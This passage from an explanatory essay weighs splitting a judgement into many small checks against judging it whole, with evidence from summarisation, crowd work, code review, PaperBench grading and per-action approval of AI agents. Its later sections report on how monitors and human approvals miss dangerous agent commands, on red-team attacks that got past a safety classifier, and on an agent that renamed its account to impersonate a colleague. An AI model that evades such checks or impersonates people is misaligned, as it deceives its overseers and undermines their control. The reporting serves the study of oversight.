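The percentages in the first two rows would fit summaries with 22 claims each, which would make the improvement only three claims. An automatic comparison with expert-written summaries over all 194 books gave the same ranking, with scores of 45.6, 42.2 and 23.5. Original sentences are a poor substitute for summaries because they take up more space per event, and the model described bits of dialogue and scenery.

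Two other automatic measures, one of which works sentence by sentence, compare a summary with the source text. Both gave their highest scores to methods that merged only original text. If the hand-checked novel is typical, a council that relied on such a measure could choose the method with the most false claims.

Adding the sentences roughly doubles what the model reads for each summary it merges, since they are about as long as the summary. This requires less reading than giving every checker in the council's tree a whole chapter, but it also restores less context. At each higher level, the program picks only from sentences it picked before, so if it leaves out the note about the seized bearings at the lowest level, no later step can recover it.

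Checking this way takes people so long that Ou and Lapata did it for only one book. They cite earlier work in which annotators needed ten hours per book, at a cost of $200 to $250, not counting the time to read it.

### Dividing, solving and merging

A low rating for a whole-book summary doesn't show whether the errors came from summarizing the passages or from combining those summaries. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, measured the steps separately on a much simpler task. Llama 3 70B had to take the letter at a given position in each word of a list and join the letters. The model decided whether to split the list, solved the short pieces, and merged the results.

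One version of the model's instructions included worked examples of other kinds of task, such as arithmetic and programming, and the other included worked examples of the letter task itself. The table shows how often the model got each kind of step right and how often it got the final answer right.

| Examples | Words in the list | Dividing | Solving | Merging | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
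| Other tasks | 5 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Other tasks | 20 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| Other tasks | 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| Other tasks | 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |
| Same task | 5 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Same task | 70 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 84% |
| Same task | 90 | 94% | 87% | 94% | 45% |

With examples of other tasks, the model divided every list correctly but got worse at merging as the lists grew. This is probably because merges near the top have to combine longer strings, while the pieces at the bottom can stay short however long the list is. With examples of the same task, merging held up better, and solving was the weakest step at 90 words. The model made only about ten calls per problem at that length, compared with about twenty at 50 words, so it was presumably splitting less and solving longer pieces.

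Final answers were poor even when single steps had high success rates, because each problem had many steps. Dividing the problem was still worthwhile for long lists. With examples of other tasks, it began to beat solving the whole list at once when lists reached somewhere between 10 and 20 words.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also give a condition for when dividing can help. Let d be the chance of dividing a problem correctly, m the chance of merging correctly, and u the chance of solving the whole problem directly. Since the parts also have to be right, dividing can improve the result only if

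d × m > u.

If a model merges answers correctly 81% of the time but would solve the undivided problem 85% of the time, dividing the problem isn't worthwhile even when the answers to the parts are perfect. Dividing can still help if the merging step repairs earlier mistakes. The researchers allowed for this by including the original problem in the merging step and allowing the model to correct the partial answers. In one case, a subtask was missing the list to be reversed, and the model detected this while merging and solved the problem directly. Wu and colleagues had wanted to let their labellers consult the source in a similar way.

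The same condition should apply to the council's checkers, with u as the chance that one person judges the whole report correctly. But we can't take the other numbers from this experiment, because people would find it easy to join two strings of letters, while a join in the bridge report requires them to decide whether a conclusion follows. The book experiment did involve people at the joins, but it measured how often they agreed, and two labellers can agree on a summary that is wrong about the book. To find the labellers' error rates, researchers could have people who have read a book and people who have seen only the summaries judge the same joins, then count how often the second group misses a fault that the first group finds.

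## Evidence from working practice: crowd work, code review, grading rubrics and agent approvals

*Context Trees* (Verroios and Bernstein, 2014) compared people who knew a whole work with people who saw only part of it, though the judgement they made was an easier one. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where strangers do small jobs for money (*crowd work*), rated the importance of each scene in a film and each passage in a short story.

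### Rating scenes without seeing the film

In the story, two police officers are accused of leaving a man to die in a burning flat. One says he was already cold when she touched him, and the other says he was still warm. The man was dead, and both officers are telling the truth. Her hands were hot from feeling her way along a hot wall, while the other officer's were cold from treating someone's burns with snow outside. The passage about the snow is therefore vital, but someone who read it alone would take it for ordinary action.

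Verroios and Bernstein cut the story into 29 passages and the film into 30 scenes. Some workers rated four consecutive pieces and saw nothing else, while others read the whole story or watched the whole film. A third group built a *context tree* by summarising a few pieces at a time, then summarising the summaries, until they had one summary of the whole plot. Other workers then read the summaries from the top of the tree down to their own branch and rated the parts of that branch.

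No part could get a higher rating than its branch, so an exciting moment in a minor subplot could not outrank the climax. If a branch had a rating of 0.5 and a worker gave its three parts 3, 3 and 6 points, the parts received ratings of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

Verroios and Bernstein compared all the ratings with those of four experienced reviewers who had seen everything. For the film, lists of up to eight scenes from the context tree contained three to four times as many of the reviewers' top scenes as lists from workers who saw only four scenes each. For the story, they contained about 50% more. Longer lists from the context tree were nearly as accurate as those from workers who had seen the whole work. When workers saw only four scenes of the film, the combined ratings of eight people per scene were no closer to the reviewers' ratings than those of two.

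A single summary sometimes provided most of the benefit. Workers who received the top summary with their passages did almost as well on the story as those who used the full tree. They did clearly worse on the film, probably because the summary left out too much of the plot. The council's two-page summary would have the same limitation.

Restoring context this way was expensive:

| What workers saw | Cost for the story | Cost for the film |
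|---|---|---|
| Four pieces only | $22 | $60 |
| The whole work | $40 | $80 |
| Their own part, with summaries from the context tree | $70 | $210 |

So it would have been cheaper to let everyone watch the film. A context tree makes sense only when the material is too long for one person. Verroios and Bernstein estimate the labour for n pieces that take T minutes each, with one worker per step and b parts at each join, as

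2Tn + 3T(n − 1)/(b − 1) minutes.

The first term covers reading every piece twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. The formula gives about 16 hours for the council's 64 passages at five minutes each, compared with seven hours for the 85 judgements in the original tree.

The experiment used only one story and one film. It also favoured methods that supply context, because a scene's importance depends by definition on the rest of the plot. Whether a table follows from forty inspection readings depends much less on the rest of the report.

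### When one person does all the parts

Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, in *Break It Down*, a 2015 experiment with 110 people, looked at division without this loss of context. Each person did one type of task both whole and in parts:

- They added up a receipt with ten items, either all at once or one line at a time with a running total.
- They sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each line contained, either all together or by comparing two lines at a time.
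- They transcribed 30 seconds of speech, either as one recording or in five pieces.

The first two tasks took longer when split into parts. Dividing the receipt added about 42 seconds according to the paper's text, but 19 seconds on top of 55 according to its statistical model. The extra time for sorting isn't surprising, because the procedure Cheng and colleagues used needs 13 or 14 comparisons on average for seven lines. People therefore had to look at about 27 lines instead of seven. Transcription took about as long either way, perhaps because people who had the whole recording already stopped it every few seconds.

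People made fewer mistakes when they worked in parts. For the receipts, the model's estimated share of wrong totals fell from about 10% to 5%, a difference of only about two people among the 42 who did this task. The evidence is stronger for the three tasks together because accuracy improved in all of them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra steps, such as writing down a running total, reduced how much people had to remember. About 77% of participants preferred the divided version. Interruptions seemed to slow people down less when they worked in parts, but the statistical evidence for this was weak.

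These were simple tasks with right answers and a known way to divide them. The same person also did every part, and the running total contained everything they needed from the earlier lines. One engineer who judged all 64 passages of the bridge report with a checklist might get a similar gain in accuracy. But that engineer would take longer than someone who read the report straight through, and the council's problem was that nobody had the time.

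### Reviewing one change as two

Programmers often check each other's work before adding it to a shared program. The author submits a set of proposed changes, called a *pull request*, and a colleague looks for mistakes. Many programmers would rather review unrelated changes separately than in one pull request.

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested whether this helps. Their participants were 12 professional developers and 16 students, who first learned their way around a small computer game by adding three features to it. They then reviewed two changes, one to the behaviour of an enemy and one that reorganised existing code. Together these came to about 100 lines and contained three deliberate defects. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received two pull requests. The p-value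 in the table is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

Splitting the change didn't help people find more defects or work noticeably faster. It also made no measurable difference to how well they understood the purpose of the changes, though they found the split version better organised. Both groups missed more than half of the defects.

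The only significant improvement was a drop in false alarms, and it is less certain than the p-value suggests. Di Biase and colleagues compared six measures of performance and deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons. With the usual correction, the drop would no longer be significant. They also count a higher number of suggested improvements as a benefit, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

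Still, dividing the work could plausibly have reduced false alarms by leading reviewers to look up more context, which they could do because they had access to the whole program. Screen recordings showed that people with two pull requests opened more related files before reaching a conclusion. One reviewer with the combined version wrongly objected that only one part of the program used a certain method, a mistake they would have avoided by looking at the other parts that used it.

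The experiment is a poor guide to trees with many checkers because it split the work only once, between largely unrelated changes, and the same person reviewed both parts. Assigning a different reviewer to each change might have saved time, but each reviewer would have known less about how the changes fitted together.

### Thousands of yes-or-no criteria

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) took division much further. In this OpenAI test, an AI agent receives a machine-learning paper and has to write code from scratch that reproduces its results. For each of the 20 papers, the team wrote a *rubric*, a tree of grading criteria with a statement such as "the paper has been reproduced" at the root. They kept dividing the criteria until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes.

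The rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, or about 416 per paper, but individual rubrics range from 69 to 1,963. Each leaf is a check on whether the code for a step looks right, whether a step ran, or whether the output matches one of the paper's results. In the longest rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves only cover whether something ran, so the number of leaves isn't a good measure of how hard a paper is to judge.

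Each rubric took several weeks to write. Two engineers drafted it, colleagues revised it, and one of the paper's authors checked it. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would help. They also tried having AI models write rubrics, but the results were unreliable and hard for people to review. Dividing a judgement into parts that others can make may therefore require an expert who understands the whole.

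Grading was slow too. Experts needed tens of hours per paper in early trials, and the team's cost comparison assumes 12 hours at $100 an hour. The team therefore built an automated judge with OpenAI's o3-mini model, which costs about $66 per attempt. It grades one leaf at a time but also receives the full paper and the most relevant files, so it processes about 50 million tokens per attempt, or roughly 120,000 per leaf. This is like giving each of the council's checkers the whole bridge report, and it is affordable only because the checker is a model.

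To test the judge, people graded attempts at five papers leaf by leaf, and the team treated these grades as correct. The judge matched them on about 83% of leaves, compared with 48% for random answers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was also 0.83. OpenAI's o1 model reached 0.84 at more than twelve times the cost.

If the judge is wrong on one leaf in six, it makes about 70 mistakes on an average rubric. Under the weakest-link rule, even a perfect attempt at the paper with the shortest rubric would pass fewer than three times in a million, assuming independent mistakes. PaperBench avoids this by scoring each attempt as a weighted average of its leaves. But averaging doesn't always cancel out the mistakes. Suppose an attempt really meets 20% of the criteria, and the judge is wrong about 17% of both the met and the unmet ones. The reported score would be 30%, because there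 are many more unmet criteria than met ones, so the judge wrongly passes more criteria than it wrongly fails.

The rubrics also contain 2,902 joins, which nobody judges. Starace and colleagues assume that an attempt that satisfies all the parts of a requirement also satisfies the requirement. A boundary error would violate this assumption. The 566 leaves that cover the final results provide some protection, because faults in how the code fits together would often show up there. The council could similarly test the bridge with a heavy load, regardless of the report's findings.

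A weighted average is useful for measuring partial progress, but it would be dangerous for the council, because a bridge report with one fatal mistake in 64 equally weighted passages would score 98%. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics don't specify exactly which requirements depend on which others, and that they can't rule out loopholes. They also expect more reliable judges not to need such small parts.

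### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

People often oversee AI agents one action at a time. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command on a user's computer. Each request is a separate check, which the user can answer without considering what all the approved commands do together.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission requests. When the agent presents a whole plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as evidence that many people click through the permission requests without reading them. That is probably part of the explanation, but most commands are harmless, and people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have noticed a danger.

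A study with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. While the testers worked on a coding task, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is another reason to doubt the constant error rate in the calculations for the bridge report. Some of the decline could be due to careless testers clicking faster and so reaching 50 requests more often.

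Asking people as well as the classifier would have added very little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%. Their overall refusal rate was 13.6%, so the commands that got past the classifier were also hard for people to catch.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automatic approval the default for many users, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in this study, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

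Many users had already found ways to avoid the requests. Anthropic says that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article about an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users gave the agent more freedom. People may stop making judgements when a method of oversight demands too many of them.

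### What an approved action can hide

Even a careful user may not be able to judge an action without knowing where it leads. For example, a routine upload of code to the team's private storage would be a leak if the destination were a public website. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past Anthropic's classifier, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether the destination is public. In a second test, with attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. All the attacks were artificial, so these figures don't measure how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

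*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that developed over many actions. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited 81 turns for an answer. A user who had to approve the renaming might have objected. But each later report that the agent was still waiting would have looked reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the earlier steps.

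Wang and colleagues had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in most of these cases no agent acted on it. A person who approves a late action without seeing the earlier record would have little chance of noticing the contradiction. These percentages depend on the model's reading of the records. In 37 of the 88 analyses that Wang and colleagues compared with human labels, the model placed the start of the trouble earlier than the step that people considered decisive. The labels mark something slightly different, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong.

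By July 2026, OpenAI was monitoring sequences of actions.

### Reviewing finished cases

People can also let an agent finish a task and then decide whether to review it. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a method for working out how much of this review an agent needs. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. A rule then determined which answers were accepted and which went to a clinician.

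GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the answers right by itself, and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. In a hospital with 1,000 such cases, using Sonnet 5 instead of GPT-5.4 would mean 96 fewer reviews. The number of reviews needed depends on how well the rule that selects cases for review picks out the wrong answers, which accuracy alone doesn't measure.

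These review rates seem high for a gain of only three or four percentage points. If clinicians reviewed a random 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and corrected every mistake they saw, accuracy would rise by more than ten points. The rates must be this high partly because Chatrath and colleagues require statistical evidence from new cases that the system meets the target, so the system needs a margin of safety. The rates apply only to this task, target and kind of rule.

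The clinician reviews a finished case, so nobody has to divide it into single actions. This avoids some of the loss of context, and the clinician can still correct a wrong answer about a past kidney injury at that stage. But the review may come too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as deleting a database that can't be recovered.

### More checks because of division or because of more work

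The number of judgements can grow because people divide each piece of work more finely or because AI produces more work, and the two effects multiply. If the council receives ten bridge reports instead of one, it needs ten judgements when an engineer reads each report whole, or 850 when it divides each report as before.

PaperBench's 8,316 criteria come from dividing only 20 papers. In the medical study, the extra reviews come from the number of cases and the rule for selecting them. With programming agents, both causes apply. Anthropic says that, among its business customers, users of automatic approval submit about 25% more pull requests. They may have been more productive to begin with, so this doesn't prove that automatic approval caused the increase.

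Suppose it did, and a developer who submitted eight pull requests a week had to approve 50 actions for each. The developer would make 400 approvals a week, and colleagues would review the eight finished pull requests. With automatic approval and 25% more output, the developer would make no routine approvals, but colleagues would have ten pull requests to review. Approving every action at that higher output would take 500 approvals.

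We can't tell from the number of pull requests alone which cause is responsible. In the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, one group had twice as many pull requests as the other for the same code. To separate the two causes, a company would have to record how much finished work its agents produce and how many judgements people make about each piece.
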